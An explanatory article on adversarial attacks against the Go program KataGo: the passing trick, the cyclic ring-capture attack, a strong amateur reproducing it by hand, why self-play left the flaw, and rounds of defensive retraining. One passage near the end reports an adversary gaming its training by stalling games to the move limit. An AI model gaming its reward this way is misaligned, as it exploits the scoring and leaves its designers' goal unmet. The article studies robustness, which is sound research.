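The shorter run produced a strange strategy. The adversary walls off one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, except for some stones it places there that a human would call dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

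The result now depends on how the rules treat the scattered stones. Two people would agree the stones are dead and remove them. The rules in these games remove them automatically only if the groups around them would survive even if KataGo passed on every turn. KataGo's groups weren't yet that secure, so the scattered stones stayed. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player.

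Suppose that after 150 moves each side has 75 stones on the board. Of Black's stones, 55 wall off a corner with 25 empty points, and the other 20 are scattered in White's area, where they touch all the remaining 186 empty points. Black scores 75 + 25 = 100. White scores 75 + 6.5 (komi) = 81.5 and loses. If the players had removed the 20 dead stones, White would have won 287.5 to 80.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, which is about as good as a top-100 European player. Training it took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. Just before the end, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

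The network was generally poor at judging when to pass. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win the game.

Even a little search defeats the trick. When KataGo looks at what follows its own pass, it finds that the adversary would pass too and KataGo would lose. With 8 visits per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to about 15%, and with 32 visits it no longer lost. The adversary did better when it modelled KataGo's search, winning 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

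### Was it only a rules trick?

The team first published the passing trick in November 2022, and Go players were unimpressed. In the Online Go Server's forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), one player called it "winning on some technicality." Another pointed out that the server's rulesets all let players remove dead stones before counting, so KataGo would win the same games there. The trick wasn't new. One member had used it against Leela Zero more than a year earlier, and a moderator remembered shutting down several programs a couple of years earlier because a cheater had learned to make them pass too soon.

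In a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one participant took the objection further, arguing that KataGo exists to play people and would win under any rules they use, and that a human opponent wants it to pass in a won position. One of the paper's authors replied that the adversary had trained under the same rules as KataGo, so it had found a failure that KataGo's training should have removed.

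This reply is stronger than the critics allowed. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any others. KataGo has an option to pass early as a courtesy, but the team had switched it off. The network is also trained to imitate the moves its own search selects, and the search avoids the fatal pass. One critic answered that such positions were probably too rare in training for the network to learn much from them, and that a program designed to search doesn't need a perfect first guess.

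The passing trick exposes a real error in the network, but hardly anyone who uses KataGo would ever lose a game to it. The team's claims about strength held up less well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, 2022) reported a win rate of over 80% against KataGo at 64 visits, a level of search it described as "near-superhuman". The team later repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches and got the much lower figures above.

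The person who started the forum thread agreed that it wasn't really a win. They would have loved to see a "true" adversarial attack but doubted that one was possible. Before the end of the month, the team posted a new version of the paper with such an attack.

### What training found once passing was blocked

FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the team had blocked the passing trick so that new adversaries wouldn't get stuck on it. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal move outside territory it can't lose. It won all 1,000 games against the old adversary. It was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when neither used search.

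The team then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. A strong Go player on the team looked through sample games from the whole run, and they show the adversary's strategy taking shape:

| Training steps so far | How the adversary won |
|---|---|
| Early on | By various small captures, mostly against the weakest KataGo network, without a clear plan |
| About 220 million | By luring KataGo into a large group with few liberties, amid many stones that KataGo could have captured; this failed against 4,096 visits |
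| About 270 million | Mostly by capturing ring-shaped groups, still rarely against a KataGo that searched |
| About 500 million and later | By capturing rings with traps that closed several moves before the capture, which also beat a KataGo that searched |

Wang and colleagues didn't know about KataGo's weakness with rings until the program found it in training. The program first exploited KataGo's trouble counting the liberties of large groups. It settled on rings later, apparently because KataGo keeps making its mistake with rings even when it searches more.

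A program that searches ahead can easily see a trap that closes one move before the capture. The team measured how many moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save its ring and the fastest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo with modest search and 8.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits. With longer training, the adversary had apparently learned to set traps that close more moves before the capture.

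### A cyclic game from start to finish

A cyclic capture can be pictured as three layers. A few white stones sit in the middle, KataGo's black stones form a closed ring around them, and more white stones form a loose wall outside the ring. KataGo has surrounded the stones in the middle, and its evaluation treats them as dead. But the ring is also surrounded, and if it has neither two eyes nor a connection to another black group, White can capture all of it.

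Wang and colleagues describe one such game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary, White, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10.

At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal judgement. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, where moves gain little, and KataGo took the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of the adversary's moves there.

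Around move 74 the adversary started using its "dead" stones. Over about the next hundred moves it built a wall around KataGo's stones in the upper left, while KataGo kept surrounding the adversary's small white group until its own stones formed a closed loop. Each of the adversary's moves could seem harmless, because KataGo was far ahead and no single move threatened to capture anything.

At move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring by playing at a point marked in the paper. According to the paper, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played somewhere else, and after that the ring could not be saved. The game went on for 109 more moves, but neither KataGo nor a human in its place could have made up for such a large capture.

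A race with simple numbers shows why a single move matters so much. Suppose the ring has five liberties left, the white stones it is fighting also have five, neither side can make two eyes, and it is Black's turn. Each side fills one liberty a turn. Black fills White's last liberty while the ring still has one, so the ring survives. If Black plays elsewhere just once, White captures the ring while the white stones still have one liberty. Real positions are messier, because some liberties belong to both sides and either side may be able to break out. But there is usually a last turn on which a defence still works, and the adversary wins if KataGo plays elsewhere on that turn.

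KataGo's win-rate estimate typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, then collapses, often only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less certain.

The attack often fails when the adversary makes a mistake. In each of ten losses that the team examined, the adversary had built a ring or something very close to one. In four of these games, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the wall or connected the ring to another group, often with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to finish the game. The attack also needs room, and the adversary managed to build rings and win only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

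### The win rates and their settings

The win rates in the table below range from 72% to 100% because the settings differ. The adversary used 600 visits a move in all these tests.

| Attack | KataGo's setting | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | No search | 1,047 of 1,048 (99.9%) |
| Cyclic attack | Patched, no search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Cyclic attack | Patched, 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
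| Cyclic attack | Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Cyclic attack | Unpatched, 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| Cyclic attack | Unpatched, 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues' headline win rate of over 97% against KataGo "at superhuman settings" is the 97.3% against the unpatched program with 4,096 visits. The adversary had trained against the patched program, which has a flaw: the patch stops it from passing in a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. An adversary from another run won by setting up such standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on the patch, since it works at least as well without it.

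More search helps KataGo, but not nearly enough to stop the adversary. At 10 million visits, over 100 times the search ELF OpenGo used to beat professionals, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The adversary played only 50 games at this setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a program that no professional could expect to beat in normal play.

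The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search didn't help, perhaps because its plan depends more on what KataGo overlooks than on calculating far ahead.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 processor-days, compared with at least 15,881 for the KataGo network it attacked, or at most 14% as much. The adversary trained on under 2% as many games as KataGo, but games against a KataGo that searches deeply take a lot of computing to produce. With 4.7% of KataGo's computing, the adversary was already winning about 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and with 7.6% it won 94%. This is why Gleave and colleagues report both 94 wins in 100 games against a superhuman KataGo with 8% of the computing and a 96% win rate with 14%. Older versions of the paper give 77%, for an adversary with less training.

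### Beaten by a novice

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The team also ran the cyclic adversary for a month on the KGS Go server, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, 23 ranks below the top amateur grade of 7 dan.

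So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. This relation is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo ratings can't describe a circle like this. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games is about 620 points stronger than the opponent. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits, an eighth of the search in the headline test, was more than 600 points above the best human. The adversary would therefore be over 1,200 points stronger than the best human, but it lost to a novice. The estimate for KataGo also relies on strength being transitive, because it is based on chains of results between programs, though KataGo's dominance over humans in ordinary games isn't in doubt.

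The novice's games are imperfect evidence because the adversary searched as if its opponent were KataGo, and so expected the wrong replies. The researchers doubt that a correct model of Wang would have made it win, because it does badly even against some other versions of KataGo. As the adversary learned to beat the strongest network, it won less often against the weakest one in its training. That weakest network plays many needless defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group under attack, apparently without the network detecting the danger.

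### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Before this attack there were good reasons to think that a program as strong as KataGo couldn't have such a hole. In a game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is always a strategy that no opponent can beat on average if the players alternate colours. Game theorists call it an equilibrium strategy. The distance of a strategy $\pi$ from that ideal is its exploitability:

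$$
\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v
$$

$u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the win rate that an opponent $\sigma$ achieves against $\pi$, and $v$ is the win rate between two perfect players, which is one half with alternating colours and no draws. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, because that would mean finding the best possible opponent against $\pi$, but any actual opponent gives a lower limit. The cyclic adversary's win rate of 0.973 against KataGo at 4,096 visits shows that this superhuman program's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, close to the largest possible value of 0.5.

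Some idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium. In one of them, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, this leads both players towards using each move a third of the time. If they responded only to the opponent's latest move, they could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

KataGo's training differs from the ideal. KataGo plays mostly against its current self and improves its answers gradually, without ever finding the best possible one. Its games also cover only a tiny fraction of possible positions. Large ring-shaped groups rarely appear when both players are trying to play well, so the network gets little practice in judging them. In self-play, a mistake goes unpenalized if the opposing copy never punishes it. Two copies that both treat rings as safe have no reason to trap one,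 whereas the adversary gained from every such mistake.

Researchers already knew that self-play can fail in non-transitive games, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. The cyclic adversary is a clear counterexample to the argument, made by some, that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so such circles would be a problem only among weak programs. But it fits the argument in one respect, because the adversary is weak by every ordinary standard and the third player in the circle is a novice.

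The weakness also seems to come from the training method rather than a programming error in KataGo. At about the same time, a DeepMind team trained an attacker against its own copy of AlphaZero, which shares no code with KataGo. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Nobody outside DeepMind could test that copy, so its strength at 800 visits is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from roughly the 300th-best player in the world to slightly better than the best.

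## How did a human player beat KataGo by hand?

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied games that the adversary had won, worked out its strategy and used it himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong bot running KataGo. He also beat Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against and seldom beat. Although a program had found the weakness, exploiting it by hand took a good deal of ordinary Go skill.

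### A 6-dan amateur

Pelrine, a researcher at FAR AI and McGill University, was the Go expert on the team that trained the adversary. American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023), which relays a Financial Times report, places him one level below the top amateur rank, which agrees with the 6 dan listed on the team's page *Game analysis*. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares this to an international master in chess, meaning an unusually skilled player who is not a professional.

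Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, the Financial Times reported in February 2023, against JBXKata005, a bot on the KGS server that runs a customised KataGo. It was the strongest bot there at the time, ranked 9 dan on the server's own scale, and Pelrine's team had no connection with it. In the game he lost, Pelrine still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Even 68% is far more than a professional could expect in normal play.

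Pelrine also won games after giving the same bot three, five and nine handicap stones. At roughly 13 points a stone, nine stones give a lead of about 110 points, and a professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

| Opponent | Search per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, on KGS | Not stated | 14 wins in 15 games |
| KataGo, early 2023 tournament network | 100,000 visits | One published win |
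| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | One published win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 games |
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 512 visits | One win, after more than 20 failed attempts |
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 4,096 visits | One win, after two failed attempts |

The games at 100,000 visits show that a person can beat KataGo even when it uses about 200 times the search at which the team already rated it far above the best human. But a single published win doesn't show how often the attack works at that level. The wins in the last two rows, from May and July 2024, were harder to get because KataGo's developers had by then been training it on ring positions for a year. The team's page *Positional adversarial training* describes these two wins.

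### The plan, step by step

Pelrine's method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, follows the adversary's plan. He lets the program surround a small group of his stones, then surrounds the ring of stones that forms around it and secures its capture before the program defends.

In his published game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had reached a position where filling in the missing part of the ring was Black's best move. KataGo's mistake was therefore neglecting the ring after completing it. White had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 none of Black's stones in that part of the board could escape. KataGo then resigned.

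The player also has to keep enough territory throughout the game for the capture to decide the result. If the ring contains 40 stones, capturing it costs the program 40 points and gives the player 40, a swing of about 80. A player who was 60 points behind would then lead by 20, but one who was 100 points behind would still lose. The adversary often gives up nearly everything else on the board, while Pelrine can play sound moves elsewhere and so needs to recover less.

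### Place, distraction and timing

Pelrine's May 2024 win against the December 2023 network with 512 visits shows his planning in the most detail. Playing Black, he took 3-3 points in two corners on moves 3 and 9, because he expected KataGo to answer along the sides. That left room for the inner group, which he began at move 19. Move 27 was unusual, meant to draw one reply immediately and another nine moves later. By move 47 he had the outline of the group he wanted KataGo to surround.

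According to press accounts, Pelrine distracted KataGo with moves in other corners. Such moves can work as distractions because KataGo's search compares the estimated value of every candidate move. If it evaluates the ring as safe, defending the ring seems to gain almost nothing, so a move that gains even a few points elsewhere ranks higher.

The attack is most delicate when KataGo has its last chance to save the ring. Like the adversary, Pelrine needs the ring to be beyond saving well before he captures it, so he gives the groups around it plenty of liberties, which lengthens the final race.

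In a number of failed attempts, Pelrine had completed every earlier step, but KataGo then defended in time. In the May game, which he won, move 277 threatened a string of white stones attached to the ring and also filled some of the ring's liberties. Connecting those stones would have killed the whole ring, and KataGo played elsewhere. Pelrine captured the string. White could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the inner group, and kept a considerable lead. But KataGo played elsewhere again, and Pelrine filled another liberty, after which White could no longer win the race.

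The team suspects that the last threat works best when it seems unrelated to the ring. Capturing the string was valuable enough by itself that Black would have played there anyway. A human opponent might also miss the move's second purpose, though probably not with so many stones at stake.

For the July win, Pelrine followed a newer adversary, which makes bigger rings, and beat the same network at 4,096 visits. The ring nearly escaped twice, at moves 172 and 180. At move 232 KataGo could still have forced a standoff with one of the surrounding groups and gained time to capture another, but it missed the chance, and Pelrine completed the capture at move 253. He had failed only twice before this win, so he probably found the bigger ring much easier to build and exploit.

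### Attacking other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two programs that had learned by methods similar to KataGo's:

| Program | Its search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |

At these settings, both programs won most of their games against a KataGo that the team already rated as superhuman. The adversary's few wins are therefore far more than a novice should get. A team member estimated in the forum thread that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world number one would be among the world's top 250. The adversary loses to a novice, so its wins must come from exploiting KataGo's weakness.

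Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero suggest that a person can adapt the attack to another program better than the adversary can. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Leela Zero had about a tenth as much search in his games as in the adversary's. But he could watch how it replied and change his plan, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves.

He also beat a program that the team built with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, at 65,536 visits. The team's page *Vision transformer* estimates that, with half as many visits, this program was about as strong as the best professionals.

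Wang and colleagues report that other human players have independently used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art. A member of the team also pointed to a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who apparently beat several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. The same player set up ring positions that Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, misjudged, and the team later listed Golaxy among the programs beaten by cyclic attacks.

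These reports don't give the players' ranks or how often they failed, and no professional seems to have used the attack in an official match. Pelrine said in 2023 that an intermediate-level player could learn it, but according to the forum post, most readers probably couldn't. The post's recipe is short but assumes that a player's "core Go skills are good". The player has to keep a small group alive inside the opponent's territory, stop the ring from breaking out, and win a capturing race that may look lost.

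Pelrine's estimate seems plausible for the KataGo of early 2023 but too optimistic for the later networks, which beat him more than 20 times before his first win with a ring. A fair test would be to teach the attack to players of several ranks and count their wins, but apparently nobody has tried that.

Some of the adversaries' tricks are much harder for a person to copy. In March 2024 Pelrine learned a different one, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing, and a dead group comes back to life. He beat the December 2023 network this way when it played with one visit. At 256 and 512 visits, several human attempts failed because KataGo never gave up the stones, even though the necessary shapes were on the board. The team suspects that the trick depends on a fine balance between the program's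 estimates for moves across the whole board, which a person can't see.

### Whose win was it?

The adversary found the weakness. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its trouble with rings before the adversary did. Pelrine recognised a general plan in the game records and carried it out in new positions, against new opponents, while playing well enough elsewhere on the board.

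Copying the obvious features of the adversary's games doesn't work. The team wrote several simple strategies by hand, partly inspired by those games. One, which played random moves as close to the edge as possible, won 45% of its games as White against an unpatched KataGo without search. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo searched with even four visits a move.

In the forum thread, one participant doubted that the victory was really human, since a training program had used a lot of computing power to find the strategy. The post's author replied that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and then beats him has still won the game. The objector answered that it becomes doubtful whether the player deserves the credit if they can question a perfect copy of Carlsen millions of times.

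The author argued that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so the computer has to provide an idea that the player can apply to many positions, as a human trainer would. Pelrine's games support this, because he won against several programs from very different positions. But he probably would have had no such idea without the adversary, so his wins show that a skilled person can exploit a weakness a machine found, not that people would have found it themselves.

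### Weaknesses that people already knew

Lee Sedol had no adversary to learn from when he beat AlphaGo in the fourth game of their match on 13 March 2016. He struggled early but took the lead towards the end, and AlphaGo resigned after nearly five hours, according to *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016). His 78th move is the one people remember, and AlphaGo's policy network had given it a probability of about one in ten thousand.

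AlphaGo probably didn't anticipate the move because that low probability meant its search would hardly have examined it. But this can't fully explain the loss, because AlphaGo could search the new position directly once the stone was on the board. It must also have misevaluated that position or the best reply. Outsiders can't check which, because they have no copy of AlphaGo.

Lee said he played the move only to trigger a bug, so his win resembles Pelrine's in that both men chose moves for their effect on a program. But Lee found one move in one position, and he lost the next game. Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo's loss to Lee would help his team identify weaknesses.

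Wang and colleagues, with help from David Wu, list several other weaknesses of Go programs that were known before the cyclic attack. The best known involves the ladder, a tactic beginners learn early. One player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it a single liberty after each move, while the other keeps extending it to escape. If the chase reaches the edge, the group dies. If it reaches a stone of the group's own color, the group escapes and the chaser's scattered stones are usually in serious trouble.

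A person can read a ladder by following one line of moves, because each side has only one sensible choice at every step. Programs often misread ladders, even with thousands of search visits, because the result can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Wu solved this by adding a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the results to KataGo's network.

Programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty, so Wu made liberty counts a direct input to KataGo's network. For the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening, he added many hand-picked variations to the training. The team's transformer program had no such training and lost to the 4-dan professional Ryan Li after misplaying that opening. In a rematch where Li agreed to avoid it, the program won by four points.

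Another old idea is Mirror Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves across the board's diagonal. It occasionally wins, but only if none of the program's ordinary good moves breaks the symmetry.

The cyclic attack is more serious than these weaknesses because it works against the best programs even when they search a great deal, wins the game outright, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Wu could add a ladder routine because everyone knew that programs misread ladders, but nobody could fix the problem with rings before it was discovered.

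### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The forum post's title says there are probably no superhuman Go programs. The post argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that where the knowledge came from doesn't change the result. By this reasoning, a program that a strong amateur can beat nearly every time, with legal moves and no help, is not better than all humans.

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, and his colleagues distinguish how well a program plays in the typical situations it trained for from how well it plays in the worst situation an opponent can create. KataGo is far ahead of humans by the first standard but was well behind Pelrine by the second. According to *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 *Scientific American* article, Wu has described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave said in the same article that his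 team had started to say "typically superhuman".

The two sides agree on the results of the games but disagree about which opponents should count. Average strength is the better guide for someone who wants a teacher or a judge of ordinary openings. But "superhuman" is misleading if it suggests that no human can beat the program, and Wu's wording avoids suggesting that.

### Was the weakness still there in 2026?

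KataGo's reputation has hardly suffered. The American Go teacher Nate Morse called the program "100% superhuman" in an interview that the blogger Frank Lantz published in August 2026, after Shin Jin-seo's handicap match. Morse also said that the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's special settings for handicap games and might strengthen it for future matches.

Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the network in that match still misjudged rings, or whether the rules barred Shin from exploiting such a weakness. The most recent wins by hand are Pelrine's from 2024, against a network using 4,096 visits a move. KataGo reportedly considered about 26,000 variations a move against Shin. The 2024 attack might have failed against the network Shin played two years later, or it might have worked with a slightly different ring.

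Shin doesn't seem to have tried the attack, so his two wins don't help answer the question. The attack needs open space and a long capturing race, which didn't suit his plan of avoiding fights.

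## Why does KataGo miss the danger, and can it be repaired?

KataGo misses the danger because its neural network mistakes vulnerable ring-shaped groups for safe ones when they are large, and its search rarely corrects the error in time. The network probably learned a way of judging groups that fails on rings, and its training rarely included a ring that exposed the fault. David Wu has trained KataGo on such positions since December 2022, and researchers have tried two other repairs. KataGo learned to beat the attacks it was trained against, but each time the researchers could train a new attack that beat it. Nobody seems to have published a test of the networks released after May 2024.

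### Counting round a ring

KataGo's network learned from the results of its games how to judge whether a group will survive. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says he thinks the method is roughly to start at any stone, follow the connected stones in each direction, and add up eyes and liberties until the stones run out. By his account, the network counts the group as strong if the total is high enough, or higher than the totals of the neighbouring enemy groups.

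This works for a group that branches like a tree, because every branch ends. In a ring, the path leads back to its starting point, so the count includes the same liberties two or more times. Suppose KataGo's black ring has six liberties and the white stones around it have eight. White wins the race to capture even if Black moves first. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, the ring appears to have 12 and to be safe.

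The design of KataGo's network makes such a method easy to learn. The network is convolutional. It processes the board in dozens of layers, and in each layer a point exchanges information mainly with its direct neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to pass along the stones one step at a time. The network can easily add to a running total along the way, but to avoid double counting it would also have to keep track of which liberties the total already includes.

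The liberty counts that Wu added to the network's input cover only groups with three liberties or fewer, which may partly explain why KataGo often detects the danger only just before it loses the ring. Small rings cause no trouble, because every ordinary eye has a ring of stones around it and the network has trained on millions of them.

### One stone makes the difference

If the closed ring confuses the network, breaking it with a single stone should remove the error. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, on an 11 by 11 board with a program they had built themselves. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning over ten trials. The researchers then swapped one stone so that the ring no longer closed. This hardly changed the fight on the board, but the program's estimate of White's chance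 fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison inside KataGo. Each layer of its network produces a few hundred channels, which are maps of the board with one number for every point. The team fed the network two positions, one with a closed ring and one without, that differed by a single stone, and compared these numbers. The numbers were still similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26.

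They also ran the ring position through a later KataGo network that had been trained against the attack. The training had changed the same few channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. Those channels therefore seem to be involved in the mistake, and the later network apparently learned to process a closed ring more like an open chain.

This narrows down where in the network the problem lies, but doesn't show what the channels compute. They could hold a liberty count that includes the same liberties twice, or a more general signal that the group is alive. Wu calls his own account an oversimplification. The evidence that closed rings cause the error is strong. Double counting is a plausible explanation, but these comparisons don't confirm it.

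### Why training left the fault in place

Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Even when a large ring appears, the group often survives, so the simple method gives the right answer despite being wrong. This is partly because a ring can live with two false eyes. A false eye is an enclosed point that normally gives no protection, because the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may also connect the other way round, so the opponent can't cut them off. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon.

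Wu had noticed the misjudgement before anyone trained the attack. He writes that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and that both had great trouble with these groups. But before the adversary, nobody had built a program that steered games towards them, so the fault looked like a curiosity.

More of the usual self-play training doesn't help. Tseng and colleagues trained two programs this way from scratch and tested them against ring attacks during training. Both became vulnerable early and showed no sign of recovering. The stronger they became at ordinary Go, the more often they lost to the original adversary, which fits that adversary's poor results against KataGo's weakest network.

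Self-play is probably not the whole cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. They tested it on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, and by their measure the attack still had a 70% chance of success. This isn't decisive, because a network that small makes plenty of other mistakes. But strong human players seldom build dangerous rings either, so the result suggests that the shortage of these rings in the training games matters more than who plays those games.

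### Why deeper search is a poor remedy

KataGo's search uses the network both to propose moves and to evaluate them. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends to give few visits to moves there until it reaches the capture itself.

KataGo's search needs many visits to reach the capture. If the capture is 12 moves ahead, counting both players, and each side has only two reasonable moves at every step, there are 4,096 lines to search. In most of them, the network's evaluation stays wrong until near the end. Search can find the capture when the sequence is short. On the 11 by 11 board, for example, KataGo gave White only a 6.5% chance of winning once it had 2,048 visits. But in a full game, the adversary's traps become inescapable too many moves before the capture for the search to find it in time.

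Tseng and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well search makes up for a weakness. As a baseline for ordinary play, they find how much more search one copy of KataGo needs to reliably beat another copy with a fixed amount. Extra search lowers the adversary's win rate, but inefficiently, because every network they tested needed more extra search than this baseline against the strongest ring attacks.

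### Training KataGo on attack positions

To repair the weakness, Wu started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides to the end and learned from the result. From mid-December 2022, these games made up 0.08% of the total, about one in 1,250. Online players kept finding new kinds of rings, and as Wu added them the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. He kept it small so that KataGo would stay strong in normal games.

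The practice worked against the attack it was based on. By May 2023 the original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against the undefended network, won none of 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. FAR AI describes Wu's repair as partly successful.

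Tseng and colleagues tested later networks, which had trained on ring positions for much longer. They trained a new attack against the December 2023 network for 1,098 processor-days, starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The paper's introduction reports a 92% win rate for its retrained attack but doesn't state the number of visits, so the 65% figure is more useful.

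This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. The researchers suspect that practice had taught KataGo to stop many versions of the attack, so that only a narrow range still worked.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, a much faster fall than after the first positions were added. The researchers then retrained the same starting adversary against the May 2024 network for only 293 processor-days. The new adversary builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when the team stopped training to save money on slow games.

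### The gift attack

The team also looked for attacks that don't use rings. They started one adversary from an early stage of the original training, before it had settled on rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary found the gift attack, which Pelrine later copied by hand against KataGo set to one visit.

The trick relies on superko, the rule against repeating a board position. Suppose KataGo, playing White, has a single stone in a narrow space with an empty point on either side. It adds a second stone on one of those points, and Black plays on the other and captures both. Capturing Black's stone would now require White to play where its first stone stood, but superko forbids this because it would restore the board from before White added the second stone. White has to play elsewhere for a turn, and Black uses the time to bring a dead group back to life.

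KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped White even if the recapture had been legal. A human would connect the stones.

The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat the best people. Its win rate drops sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. It won no games against the 2022 network or the team's own program, even when they used just four visits. Wu examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the gift positions too, so the adversary had probably specialised in steering one particular network into them. After he added such positions to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network with 512 visits.

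This adversary also learned an unintended tactic in training, which was to stall. Training games stopped after 900 moves, and the board was scored as it stood. The adversary dragged games out with endless ko fights, and 59% of games reached the limit. The stalling stopped after the researchers began counting such games as losses, and then as worse than losses.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

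Since KataGo could learn to beat any fixed attack, the researchers tried to work through the possible attacks one after another. They started with the undefended 2022 network and ran nine rounds. In each round, KataGo first trained on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest self-play. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. Attacks made up a far larger share of KataGo's training games than they had in Wu's training.

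In each round, KataGo soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were very weak at ordinary Go.

The last adversary was trained against the final version of KataGo, which had no further defence training. It won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all its predecessors, it captured rings. The adversaries varied the size and place of the ring, and especially the small group inside it. One built a very large inner group, others added ko fights, and the last used a compact diamond. These differences don't matter to a human, because the defence is to capture the inner group in time. KataGo seems to have learned each version separately without learning this general defence.

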